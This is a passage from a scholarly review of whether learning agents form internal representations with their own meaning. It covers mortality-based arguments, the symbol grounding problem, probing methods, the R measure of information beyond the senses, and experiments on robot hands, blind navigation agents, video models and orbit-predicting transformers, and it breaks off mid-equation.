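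Van Hateren's simulations of evolution show that the mechanism helped agents adapt, but not that it creates reference, which is a further philosophical claim. Under the theory, the states of most artificial foragers would also fail to refer, because their memories do not feed into an estimate of their own reproduction. Van Hateren thinks that machines able to reproduce without limit would probably be unacceptable, and leaves open whether other goals could give machines' states aboutness.

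A more recent argument relies on vulnerability and mortality instead of reproduction. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) call an agent mortal if it can enter a state from which it can never recover, and vulnerable if its surroundings can damage its ability to avoid such states. Ordinary simulated agents are not mortal in this sense, because the programmer resets them after each failure. A mortal and vulnerable agent has to keep many future options open to survive for long, and Christov-Moore and colleagues expect this to make it learn causal models that carry over to new situations.

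Christov-Moore and colleagues propose a framework for testing this but report no experiment. Their argument also concerns what mortality would cause an agent to learn, not what makes its states refer to something. An agent that dies permanently can't learn from its own death, so any learning about death has to come from near misses, selection among many agents, or what one agent leaves to another. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes an earlier system, *aRtificiaL Death*, in which each agent died irreversibly but a new one received "stories", sequences of events from the previous agent's life.

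Ma and Narayanan regard survival as a difficult, long-term goal with no special status, and argue that a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could demand just as much intelligence. An agent needs a way to tell good states from bad ones, but it can get this from outside feedback. Pezzulo and colleagues give the body a larger role, since even simple animals need some model of their internal condition to regulate it. This is evidence about how animals' models develop, but it does not show that an agent without a living body couldn't acquire a model.

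The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ma and Narayanan ask what intelligence requires, and allow that an intelligent program might not care about anything. Supporters of the argument from stakes ask what could make a state meaningful to the agent itself. They would object that if feedback comes from outside the agent, the agent's goals belong to someone else.

### Whether an energy counter brings in the designer's meaning

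The same worry lies behind a strict condition that Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi set in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005). They require an agent to develop the meanings of its symbols from scratch, without its designer installing any in advance or supplying them later. The agent may have sensors, memory and learning procedures, provided that these do not already contain meanings. They reviewed eight proposals, including Harnad's, and concluded that all of them failed.

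Taddeo and Floridi illustrate the problem with PERC, an imaginary robot that watches the world through a camera and is supposed to form the category "quadruped animal". If PERC learns from labelled examples, the category comes from whoever labelled them. They think learning without labels fails too, because the network needs built-in biases and a person has to check whether its categories make sense.

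This second argument is weaker. A person who checks the categories finds out what the network has learned, but the network may have learned it without the check. At the food patch, the next smell corrects the agent's forecast whether or not anyone examines its memory. Building in a bias also doesn't always build in a meaning. Pezzulo and colleagues note that some of the brain activity animals use to navigate appears before they have ever navigated, so if every built-in bias broke the rule, animals would break it too.

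Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that nothing can meet the condition, not even Taddeo and Floridi's own later solution. He thinks the useful task is to explain and reproduce what meaning enables an agent to do, and sets aside the question of how physical things could have meaning at all.

An energy counter is a good test of the condition. The case against saying that it has a function for the agent is that the designer decides what fills it, how fast it falls and what happens at zero. If the designer had made stones raise the counter instead of food, the agent would have learned to look for stones. Even the name "energy" is the designer's interpretation of a number. On this view, the agent's values come from the designer, and so does any meaning that depends on them.

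The counter can be defended because it contains no information about what the agent should believe. It doesn't identify the patch, divide its conditions into "rich" and "poor", or indicate which condition currently holds. Animals don't choose to be hungry either, and if their inherited need for food is compatible with their states having their own meaning, it is hard to see why a programmed need should rule this out for an agent.

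Whether a reward gives a state a function for the agent depends on how the designer calculates it. A point for correctly signalling "rich" does not, because it is a label in another form, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's reward does, because it depends only on changes in the agent's body. Some systems combine labels with changes in the agent's internal state. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* describes work by Fujita and colleagues in which a robot linked the names of objects to predicted changes in its own internal variables. People supplied the names, but the objects' importance came from the robot's internal variables.

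On this reading, a forager with an energy counter can develop its own state about the patch, even though a designer gave it its need for food. Those who think that meaning requires mortality would still object if the programmer restarts the agent whenever its energy reaches zero. But two copies of a trained forager, one that the computer will restart at zero energy and one that it will erase, could have the same memories and make the same choices until their energy runs out. If only the second has states about the patch, then saving a backup would remove that meaning without changing anything inside the agent. Experiments can test whether the threat of erasure changes what agents learn, but no measurement of these two copies while they are running could show that only one has states about the patch.

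## Whether the process can be read from the agent's memory when the senses are silent

An agent's memory can represent a hidden process only if it carries information about that process. The clearest time to look for this information is when the agent can't sense the process, because any information about it in the agent's internal state must then come from what the agent sensed earlier. The information should be there if learning to predict is enough to produce representations, but it will often be missing if agents rely mostly on good coupling with the world.

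### How a probe works

Experimenters usually look for the information with a probe, a small model trained to guess the state of the hidden process from the agent's internal state. They run the trained agent and record its internal state at every step, along with the true state of the process, which is easy to look up in a simulation. They then freeze the agent, train the probe on some of the records, and score it by how well it guesses on the rest. Only the probe learns from the true states, because its errors never feed back into the agent.

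The simplest probe is a weighted sum. For the food patch,

probability of "rich" = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + c)

where h₁ to hₙ are the values of the memory units, training chooses the weights w and the constant c, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. If one unit tends to be higher after a smell, training gives it a large positive weight.

The best score a probe can achieve depends on the process. Suppose the agent sniffs the patch once and then spends k steps out of range. Even with a perfect memory of the sniff, the best possible guess about the patch is right with probability 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8ᵏ. That is 75 per cent at the moment of the sniff, 70 per cent one step later and under 53 per cent after ten steps. A probe that scores 70 per cent after one step has therefore reached the maximum, and a score near 50 per cent after ten steps is not evidence of a bad memory.

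A good score shows that the probe can extract the information from the agent's memory, but not that the agent uses it, as Allchin's networks showed. A bad score is harder to interpret, because the probe may be too simple to read the code. For example, a weighted sum can't read a code in which "rich" means that exactly one of two units is active, although a slightly larger probe can. But a large probe may compute the belief itself. If an agent's memory held only a list of its last ten sniffs, a powerful probe could learn to apply Bayes' rule to the list, and the belief about the patch would then be in the probe instead of the agent.

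Researchers have used probes on agents that navigate without sight, networks that learn to simulate games, and energy-limited foragers such as those Hayes trained. A probe's score means little in any of these cases without something to compare it with.

### What to compare the score with

The most important baseline for testing whether the agent remembers is a probe given only its current sensor readings, because the senses are seldom completely silent. A hand that has just let go of a ball has its fingers in a slightly different position from one that has let go of a box, so a probe could identify the object from the sensors alone. The accuracy of a probe on the agent's internal state is evidence of memory only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of the sensor probe.

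Another comparison uses an untrained network. Each input to a recurrent network leaves a trace that may take several steps to fade, even when the connections are random. If a probe can read the last smell as accurately from the untrained network as from the trained one, training did not produce the memory. The comparison is just as useful for networks that process images, because a random network preserves much of the information in an image.

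Researchers can test the probe itself by training it on arbitrary labels. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks of this kind for networks that process language. They gave each word an arbitrary label, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They recommended reporting how far the score on the real task exceeds the score on the control task.

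The same idea works for the food patch. An agent that has sniffed ten times has one of 1,024 possible histories of smells. An experimenter could label each history "rich" or "poor" by coin toss and train a probe on those labels. If the probe predicted them nearly as well as it predicted the patch's real condition, its success on the real condition would mainly show that it can memorise histories. The control distinguishes a memory organised around the patch from one that only keeps enough raw detail for the probe to work with.

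### Measuring information beyond the sensors

A probe's score depends on the probe. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a measure that avoids training one. They call it R, and it is the information that an agent's internal states M share with the environment E beyond what the sensors S already reveal:

R = I(E; M | S) = H(E | S) − H(E | M, S)

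H(E | S) is the uncertainty about the environment, in bits, that remains for someone who knows the sensor readings. H(E | M, S) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the agent's internal state. R is the difference, so it measures how much information about the environment the internal state adds to the sensor readings.

Take the forager one step after it has sniffed once, stored the result and left. Its sensors now read the same whatever the patch is like, so they leave the full 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the patch is rich. With probability 0.55 the memory holds "smell". The patch is then rich with probability 0.682, which leaves 0.902 bits of uncertainty. With probability 0.45 the memory holds "no smell", the patch is rich with probability 0.278, and 0.852 bits remain. Therefore

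R = 1 − (0.55 × 0.902 + 0.45 × 0.852) = 1 − 0.880 = 0.12 bits

For an agent without memory, knowing the internal state changes nothing, and R is zero.

| Silent steps since the sniff | R with a perfect memory of the sniff (bits) | Best possible probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.076 | 66.0% |
| 5 | 0.020 | 58.2% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 52.7% |

R subtracts the sensors' contribution to exclude information that memory only copies from them. At the moment of the sniff, a memory unit that copies the sensor has 0.19 bits of information about the patch, but its R is zero because the sensor provides all of it. Marstaller and colleagues compare such a unit to a digital camera, whose internal state corresponds closely to the scene but only repeats what came in through the lens. If the forager stays by the patch and sniffs again, its record of the first sniff adds 0.09 bits of information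 about the patch to what the new reading provides.

However, the measure is easier to satisfy than this suggests. A camera that kept its last picture would have a positive R as soon as the scene was out of view. The forager, likewise, needs to store only its last sniff to retain 0.12 bits. Detecting a better memory would require a comparison with the most that any memory could hold. If the agent sniffs twice in a row before it leaves, a memory of only the last sniff still carries 0.12 bits one step later, whereas a belief that combines both sniffs carries 0.17.

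### How the measure grew in evolved agents

Marstaller and colleagues used R to follow agents through simulated evolution. They adapted Beer's shape-sorting task so that an agent could not succeed without memory. The agent moves along the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid while a block falls towards it, drifting one cell left or right at each step. The agent has to catch blocks two cells wide and avoid blocks four cells wide. Its four sensors point upwards, with a two-cell blind gap in the middle. Only three of the eight possible sensor patterns identify the block's size, and no single pattern shows which way the block is drifting. The agent therefore has to combine readings from at least two moments to work out where the block will land.

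This experiment resembles the food patch more than most do, because the block moves by its own rule whether or not the agent can see it. The training signal is less similar because, as in Beer's experiment, fitness depended on treating the two sizes differently, so selection directly favored agents that distinguished them.

Marstaller and colleagues evolved two kinds of controller, each with 16 nodes. One was a neural network whose connections and connection strengths could both change. The other was a Markov brain, a network of logic gates whose nodes are either on or off. They evolved each kind 200 times, for 10,000 generations per run, and tested each agent on all 80 possible starting positions. To calculate R, they described the world in four yes-or-no facts, including the block's size, its direction and the side of the agent it was on.

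On average, R rose over the generations in both kinds of controller, from the low values typical of random networks. R and performance both rose further in the Markov brains than in the neural networks. Evolution produced a perfect Markov brain in 18 of the 200 runs, while the best neural network made the right choice in 77 of the 80 tests. Among the Markov brains at the end of evolution, fitter agents tended to have a higher R, with a correlation of 0.55. The correlation among the neural networks was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero.

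The Markov brains therefore support the claim that selection on a task with a hidden process favours memories of that process. The neural networks are harder to interpret. Marstaller and colleagues suggest that these networks had trouble forming memories, but the way R was measured may partly explain the result. To calculate R, they rounded each neuron's graded activity to on or off, which can only remove information. They argue that this does not bias the measure, but their argument strictly holds only when the scale is divided very finely, and they divided it once, at zero. A network that kept a graded estimate, like the fading belief about the food patch, could have lost much of its R in this step.

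The evolved network's internal states shared more information with the world two steps earlier than with the present world or the world three steps earlier. Marstaller and colleagues attribute this to the time the network needs to compare two readings. The same pattern would also appear if the memory partly retained recent sensor readings, because the measure subtracts the information in the present readings but not in those from two steps earlier.

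### A robot hand that predicts only its own body

Amos, Dinh and colleagues (2018) ran the classic test of a pure prediction objective in an embodied agent in *Learning Awareness Models*. They simulated a prosthetic hand with 13 motors and 132 sensors, which measured joint angles and torques, pressure on the skin and fingertip acceleration. In each episode, a box, cylinder or ellipsoid of random size lay on a table under the hand. The hand, which had no camera, closed around the object and opened again three times in a fixed routine.

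A recurrent network learned only to forecast the sensor readings. It updated its memory in two stages, much as a belief state is updated. A predictor first changed the memory to allow for the latest motor command, much as the forager's belief fades while it is away. A corrector then adjusted the memory to fit the new sensor readings, as Bayes' rule adjusts the forager's belief when a smell arrives. During training, the network also had to forecast many steps ahead from every moment of the episode, without corrections. Forecasting that far makes it useful to remember the shape of an object that the hand isn't touching, because the shape adds little to a forecast of the next instant but a lot to one that reaches the next grasp.

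Amos and colleagues then froze the network and trained a probe to name the shape of the object from its memory. They compared the probe with three other classifiers:

- A network that saw only the present sensor readings. It picked up whatever the position of the opening fingers gave away.
- A recurrent network with random, untrained connections, of which only the final readout learned to name the shape.
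- A recurrent network trained from the start to name the shape, which served as an estimate of the best possible result.

At the peak of a grasp, even the current sensor readings should reveal the object's shape. After the hand let go, the probe could still identify the shape from the predictive network's memory, which Amos and colleagues take as evidence of a persistent representation. The comparisons rule out two simpler explanations, that the fingers revealed the shape and that any recurrent network would have retained it. Amos and colleagues report classification loss, which penalises confident mistakes, rather than accuracy, so the curves show which method did better but not how often the probe was right. They also did not scramble the labels to check whether the probe was memorising, although memorising would have been a poor strategy on new episodes, with only three shapes and objects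 of varying size and orientation.

The network remembered more when the hand explored. Amos and colleagues replaced the hand's fixed routine with movements whose consequences the network was least certain about, plus some random variation, and the hand began to play with the object. A probe on the resulting network did better than one on the original network when the hand was not touching anything. This agrees with the reasoning of Baltieri and colleagues, who showed that an agent with a narrow routine needs only a narrow model.

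They also used the network to plan movements. When the goal was to make future sensations as predictable as possible, the hand pulled away from the object, although no sensor reported the object directly. When the goal was high fingertip pressure, the hand usually grasped the object, but sometimes it made a fist and pressed its fingers into its own palm, so achieving high pressure did not always require the object.

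In a second experiment, Amos and colleagues fixed a foam wedge to a turntable, turned it to a random angle and had a real robot hand grasp and release it twice. After training the network on 1,093 trials, they could recover the wedge's orientation from its memory on 47 others. The test set was small, and the hand occasionally pushed the wedge round by 10 or 20 degrees, which was not recorded. Still, the result shows that the method did not depend on a simulation's clean signals.

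The main limitation of both experiments is that the hidden property never changed by itself. A cylinder remained a cylinder throughout the episode, so the network had to remember the object's shape but never had to update an estimate without sensory input.

### Later work on predicting touch

Robotics has since applied the idea on a larger scale. According to the survey *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (2026), newer models forecast future touch and vision together, or an internal summary of both, and one system, RoboPack, infers hidden physical properties of objects from past touch. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) applies the argument for prediction to touch. For example, to forecast how far an object will slide when pushed, a robot needs to infer the friction, which it can't determine from geometry alone. A probe would still be needed to confirm that the robot's internal state contains this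 information.

*Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) applies probes to LingBot-Touch, a touch encoder trained to predict internal summaries of tactile signals. With the encoder frozen, one probe forecasts how the force on each finger will change over the next four frames. The evaluation includes a type of sensor absent from the encoder's training, which extends the range of bodies well beyond a single hand. But the probe's score doesn't measure memory for an object the hand has let go, because the forecast concerns a contact already under way and the probe also receives the future positions of the finger joints.

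The field's emphasis has also shifted. *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* recommends judging predictive models by whether they help a robot choose actions, avoid failures and recover from them, as well as by how accurate their forecasts are. This is a sensible standard for engineers, but a robot can meet it without anyone learning what its memory contains.

### Questions about a room

Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) found in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* that the form of the prediction objective matters a great deal. Their simulated agents explored an L-shaped room that contained objects of 50 kinds in 10 colours, arranged differently in every episode. An agent saw only what was in front of it. It earned a point for each object it visited for the first time, and the points became available again once it had visited every object.

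The agents had the same recurrent design and reward, but differed in whether and how they were trained to predict future views. One had no predictive loss. Another used contrastive prediction, learning to distinguish the view it would actually have several steps later from views taken from other episodes. A third used a method called SimCore to predict the future view pixel by pixel.

The probe was a network that took the agent's memory and a question in English, such as what shape the red object was or how many blue objects there were, and gave a one-word answer. Das and colleagues scored the answer at the last step of the episode, when the relevant object was often out of sight. They also trained one agent directly on the answers. To measure how accurate guessing could be, they gave another probe the questions without any images.

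| What the agent learned from | All questions | Shape of an object | Colour of an object | Number of objects of one colour | Colour of an object near another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (question only) | 29% | 4% | 10% | 24% | 9% |
| Reward only | 31% | 4% | 10% | 38% | 9% |
| Reward and contrastive prediction | 32% | 6% | 8% | 39% | 10% |
| Reward and pixel prediction (SimCore) | 60% | 72% | 81% | 57% | 59% |
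| Reward and the answers themselves | 63% | 96% | 81% | 57% | 72% |

The overall scores start as high as 29 per cent because some questions have yes-or-no answers that are easy to guess. The questions about shape and colour are more informative. An agent with only the exploration reward visited every object, usually more than once, but a probe could identify their shapes no better than by guessing. Pixel prediction raised the score to 72 per cent.

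Contrastive prediction did not help at all, even though it improved exploration about as much as pixel prediction did. Both agents learned to predict, so the general claim that prediction produces representations of hidden facts needs to specify what the agent has to predict. One likely reason for the difference is that a contrastive agent can often pick out the true future view by a coarse feature, such as its distance from a wall, whereas an agent that has to draw the view needs to know what is there. The proofs about causal states cover perfect predictors, and the contrastive agent may have done well at its task without needing to remember the furniture.

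Das and colleagues tried probes of different depths, up to 12 layers. Deeper probes extracted more from the SimCore agent's memory, so the absolute scores depend partly on the probe's size. But no depth made the reward-only agent's memory readable, which suggests that the information was missing and not just hard to extract. The researchers also withheld certain combinations of colour and shape from the probe's training. For example, a probe trained on blue cars and green tables might be tested on a blue table. It scored lower on these combinations than on familiar ones but well above chance, so it had not merely memorised pairs. The agents ranked in the same order in a second simulated environment, without any adjustment.

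This experiment also has gaps. It included no probe on the final image alone, so some answers may have come from an object that happened to be in view. That is unlikely to explain a score of 72 per cent, because the reward-only agent also received that image and its scores on shape and colour stayed at chance. The agent was also rewarded for visiting the objects. Although the reward did not identify them by name, it gave the agent a reason to look at them that a pure predictor would lack. Finally, the room, like the shape in the robot hand, did not change by rules of its own. Remembering where things were while looking elsewhere does test persistence, but the agent had no reason to become less certain as time passed.

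### A predictor without a memory

In *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, Fang (2026) removed the reward as well. An agent moved at random through an empty room of eight by eight cells, seeing a seven-by-seven patch from its own point of view. An encoder compressed each view into 32 numbers, and a second network learned to predict the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the agent's action. Fang then trained a simple probe to read from the encoder's output which of four directions the agent was facing.

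After 100,000 steps the probe read the direction correctly 64.7 per cent of the time, averaged over three runs. Chance is 25 per cent, but the probe was right 54.7 per cent of the time even with an untrained encoder. Random connections therefore accounted for three quarters of the improvement over chance, and training added the last ten percentage points. Fang reports this gain as significant at p < 0.01, with a t statistic of 3.5. If there were three runs on each side, the p-value should be about 0.025, so the gain is probably real but less certain than reported. Training also made the encoder's outputs more similar for places that were close together. The correlation between the closeness of places and the similarity of their outputs was 0.144, against 0.029 for the untrained encoder.

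None of this can show persistence, because the encoder receives only the present view. The sensor reading determines its output, so I(E; M | S) is zero however well it has learned. In an empty square room the bare walls look alike, so a single view often doesn't show which way the agent is facing. An agent with a memory could work this out by keeping count of its turns since it last saw something distinctive. Fang's encoder cannot do this, and its score stays well short of perfect. The experiment is evidence for a different and weaker claim, that learning to predict can organise what an agent perceives.

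Fang also claims that prediction and the readable information both depend on the geometry of the room. Over one run, prediction errors fell as the probe's score rose, with a correlation of −0.61. But many things change steadily during training, and once Fang removed the general trend, the correlation shrank to −0.25 and was no longer significant.

The prediction error is also a doubtful measure here. The network predicts the encoder's own outputs and never has to reconstruct the view, so the error can fall simply because the outputs move closer together. In the run that Fang reports in detail, the average distance between outputs dropped from 0.029 to 0.002. That drop alone would shrink squared errors by a factor of about 200, even if the predictions captured no more of the differences between views than before.

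To test for a common cause directly, Fang strengthened a training term that pulls all the encoder's outputs towards a standard distribution. At a hundred times the original strength, the probe's score reached 61.3 per cent and then fell to 26.8 per cent, close to chance. Fang describes prediction and readable direction as collapsing together. But by then the encoder had begun to give the same output for every view, which removed all information from it, including information unrelated to geometry. Fang acknowledges that the result could mean only that both abilities need some informative code. It also isn't clear in what sense prediction failed, since a constant is trivially easy to predict. Evidence for a common cause would have to come from an experiment that removes spatial information and leaves the rest in place.

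Fang reports a failed attempt that is more informative than this manipulation. In a larger environment of four rooms joined by narrow doorways, the probe's score never passed 30 per cent. The agent moved at random and spent less than 3 per cent of its steps outside the room where it started, so it had very little experience of most of the environment it was supposed to learn about.

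## Whether the same state is used again in new situations

Most of these experiments trained and tested the probe in the same kind of situation, so they can't show whether the agent would use its memory in a different kind. Researchers call at least three different results generalisation, and not all of them show reuse.

An agent that succeeds in a new setting may have reused an old memory or formed a second, unconnected one. If a probe trained in one setting also works in another, the agent's memory has the same format in both, but this doesn't show that the agent makes use of the shared format. An agent reuses a state in the full sense when it puts that state to a new use. For example, the forager would do this if it had only ever used its memory of rich patches to find food, and now used it to avoid a predator that hunts at those patches.

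### Testing for a shared format

Neuroscientists look for a shared format by measuring cross-condition generalisation. They train a decoder (their name for a probe) in some conditions and test it in others. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* contrasts this with ordinary decoding, where the decoder is trained on some trials from every condition and tested on new trials from those same conditions. If a linear decoder still works in conditions it wasn't trained on, these researchers say the variable has an abstract format.

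Suppose the forager's map has patches in both its west and east halves. An experimenter trains a decoder to read "rich" from the agent's memory in the west and then tests it in the east. The table shows three ways two memory units could hold the information. Each pair of numbers gives the units' values.

| Code | West, rich | West, poor | East, rich | East, poor | Decoder trained on both halves | Decoder trained in the west, tested in the east |
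|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 100% | 100% |
| Separate | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 100% | 50% |
| Partly reversed | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | 100% | 0% |

The ordinary decoder reads all three codes perfectly, so its accuracy can't distinguish between them. In the shared code, the first unit tracks richness everywhere, so a decoder trained in the west also works in the east. In the separate code, the first unit stays at zero in the east, so the western decoder does no better than chance there. In the partly reversed code, the first unit changes in the opposite direction in the east. The western decoder relies mostly on that unit, so it is wrong every time.

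The shared code can keep the patch's location. An abstract of work on monkeys in *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), with Marcus Benna as corresponding author, makes this point about abstraction in general. A group of neurons that represents one abstract variable by dropping every other detail can represent only that variable. With a suitable arrangement, the group can represent several variables at once, as the two units in the first row do with richness and location.

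If patches smell the same in both halves of the map, an agent that stored only the last smell would pass the test. Training the decoder on patches the agent knows by smell and testing it on patches the agent knows by colour would be much more demanding. Das and colleagues ran a similar test with unfamiliar combinations of colour and shape.

### Shared formats in brains

Benna and colleagues found this kind of arrangement in two frontal areas and the hippocampus of monkeys doing a task whose rules kept reversing. They also found it in a simulated network trained by ordinary error correction, so it doesn't require anything unique to brains.

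Learning can create a shared neural format for different cues. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* studied neurons in monkeys as they learned to distinguish two contexts, which were signalled by one pair of colours (blue and green) and also by a second pair (pink and khaki). Early in learning, a neuron's preference for one context in the first pair did not predict its preference in the second (correlation −0.15). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair of colours worked on the other. This resembles the test with smelled and coloured patches, because different cues signalled the same context.

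The partly reversed code also has a counterpart in the human hippocampus. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, researchers trained a decoder on hippocampal activity to classify a person's own position as on the left or right of a screen. The same decoder scored 0.73 on the position of prey the person had chosen and 0.32 on the position of prey the person had not chosen, where 0.5 is chance. A score as far below chance as 0.32 means that the activity carried the position of the unchosen prey in a related format, but with left and right tending to be swapped.

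These results concern the format of the code, but none of them shows that the animal or person acted on the shared part of it. The monkeys' tasks also gave them a reason to distinguish the contexts.

### A memory that a second agent could use

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, went further by giving one agent's memory to another. Their agents moved through simulated copies of real buildings. Each agent could go forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. It sensed only its position and heading relative to its starting point, and knew the goal's location in those coordinates. It could not see or feel walls, but if it tried to move forward and its position changed by less than usual, it had presumably hit something.

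The agent had a recurrent memory of 3,072 values and no component designed for mapping. After training in 483 interiors, it reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of trials in buildings it had never entered. Its average path efficiency was 62.9 per cent, which Wijmans and colleagues calculated by dividing the length of the shortest path by the length of the path taken, counting failures as zero. A hand-written rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way scored 46 per cent, even when an oracle supplied the direction to turn at each wall.

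The researchers then started a second agent of the same design with the first agent's final memory. The second agent had to make the same trip from the beginning. It had no additional senses, and its paths were 85.0 per cent efficient.

Only part of the 22-point improvement came from the memory. The second agent didn't attempt trips on which the first had failed, and leaving those out would raise the first agent's score to about 66 per cent. Wijmans and colleagues therefore trained other second agents that began with an empty memory. The agent with the transplanted memory scored 13 points higher than these controls, which is a fairer measure of the memory's benefit. Memories from an untrained network that had followed the same route were no better than empty ones, so the useful content came from training.

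A list of the first agent's moves would not explain how the second agent left out detours, or how it did equally well when it had to travel back from the goal to the start. The second agent also crossed floor that the first had not covered, although mostly by cutting corners. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first agent's, and 0.55 metres on the return journey. A separate network could draw a rough floor plan from the memory. This plan's overlap with the true one was 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for memories from an untrained agent.

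This is good evidence that the memory has a common format, because the second agent had to use memories of buildings that neither agent had encountered in training. It is weaker evidence that an agent reuses its own states, because the first agent never had to use its memory for anything new. Wijmans and colleagues trained the second agent specifically to work with such memories, and trained it separately for the return trip.

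Two other features limit what the experiment shows about unaided learning. The walls did not move, so the agent had nothing to update while it was elsewhere. The reward at each step also depended on how much the agent had shortened its true walking distance to the goal, which the simulator calculated from the floor plan and the agent could not have measured itself. This reward carried more information about the walls than an energy counter would, although it did not describe them.

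Agents needed varied training to navigate new buildings. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single building with fixed coordinates, it learned nearly perfect routes there but failed every trial in a new building. Agents with rich sensory input may also not need a map. For agents with a depth camera, a floor plan drawn from the trained agent's memory overlapped with the true plan by 40.1 per cent, slightly less than the 42.9 per cent for an untrained agent, though the trained agent scored better on another measure of accuracy. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution, which fits Beer's finding that an agent with a constant view of its target did not need a stored category.

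### Discrete codes from a video model

A symbol-like state should be distinct as well as reusable. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, looked for distinct states in V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The model learned by predicting its own internal summaries of hidden regions in each clip, rather than their pixels. Liu froze the model and used vector quantisation to round each of its internal states to one of eight codes. The rounding layer learned from 48 short clips of five activities, without being told which activity each clip showed.

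Liu then compared pairs of activities. The code for a clip was the one that occurred most often among its 1,568 patches.

| Comparison | Codes in the first activity | Codes in the second activity | Information reported by Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery and bowling | Almost all code 5 | About 90% code 5, 10% code 4 | 0.036 bits |
| Kite flying and high jump | About 90% code 5, 10% code 4 | Almost all code 5 | 0.036 bits |
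| Archery and marching | Almost all code 5 | About 70% code 5, 20% code 4, 10% code 3 | 0.117 bits |

Liu compares these figures with a maximum of 3 bits, the capacity of eight codes, but both the unit and the maximum need correcting. The table's percentages give 0.036 and 0.117 only with natural logarithms; in bits, the values are about 0.052 and 0.169. A code can supply at most 1 bit about which activity a clip shows, because each comparison involves only two. The codes therefore carried between 5 and 17 per cent of the possible information, which is more than Liu's percentages suggest but still little.

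The evidence for even these differences is weak. With about ten clips per activity, the first two comparisons each depend on a single clip. In the third, three of the ten marching clips had an unusual code and none of the archery clips did. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in five. Liu reports very small p-values but acknowledges that the calculation treated patches from the same clip as if they were independent.

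Liu concludes that the model represents different activities as gradual variations on a common core. This is plausible for a model trained to predict, because archers and marchers obey the same physics. The result would resemble the graded belief about the food patch more than a set of words. But eight codes may have been too few to show finer distinctions, and the fact that the codes are distinct isn't evidence either way, because the rounding layer made them so. V-JEPA 2 also learned from these videos without a body, and Liu did not test whether anything used the codes for a new purpose.

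### Accurate orbits without a reusable law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested reuse by giving a trained network new tasks. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

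A physicist who understood the orbits could also work out the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further on examples of the correct force, but it did not extend them in the way that Newton's law does. They then ran a formula-searching program on the network's answers for five samples of solar systems, and it found a different wrong formula for each. When they gave another learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

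The test may have been unfair in one respect. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network that has learned only from orbits has little chance to discover it. This can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas left out distance.

Another of their tests is closer to an embodied agent's problem. The network received a series of moves along a line with five positions and learned to predict the next move. Some moves are impossible at the ends of the line, so the network needed to keep track of the position. Vafa and colleagues then assigned each position a 0 or a 1 at random and trained the network on a few examples. A network that reuses its record of position should give the same answer for any two series of moves that end at the same position, and often different answers for series that end at different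 positions.

| Network | Consistency for the same position | Separation of different positions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.268 | 0.742 |
| Transformer, trained to predict moves | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM), no earlier training | 0.456 | 0.718 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM), trained to predict moves | 0.782 | 0.921 |

A perfect score is 1. Every network trained on moves had learned to predict only legal ones, so their performance on the original task did not reveal these differences. The recurrent network reused much of what it had learned, while the transformer improved on one measure and got worse on the other. This matters for foragers because they usually have recurrent memories. But the scores fell as Vafa and colleagues added positions to the line, and even five positions is a small number.

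The networks tended to confuse positions that allow the same next moves, such as the three in the middle of the line. In Othello, a network asked to reconstruct the board often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Causal states have to separate histories that differ in any possible future, but these networks seem to have generalised mainly from differences in the next step, which their training rewarded most directly.

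### Whether the law was missing or the network had no need for it

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the orbit network had failed for avoidable reasons. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network an unrelated starting code for each bin, so it had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it never did so accurately. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors.

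Liu and colleagues also varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe explained 99.8 per cent of the variation in the size and shape of the planet's ellipse and about 90 per cent of the variation in the force. With two positions, it explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in the force but recovered the ellipse less well. They describe the first network as Keplerian, because it continues a curve, and the second as Newtonian.

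The second result follows quite closely from the task. If a planet was at r(t−Δ) and is now at r(t), then for a short time step Δ its next position is approximately

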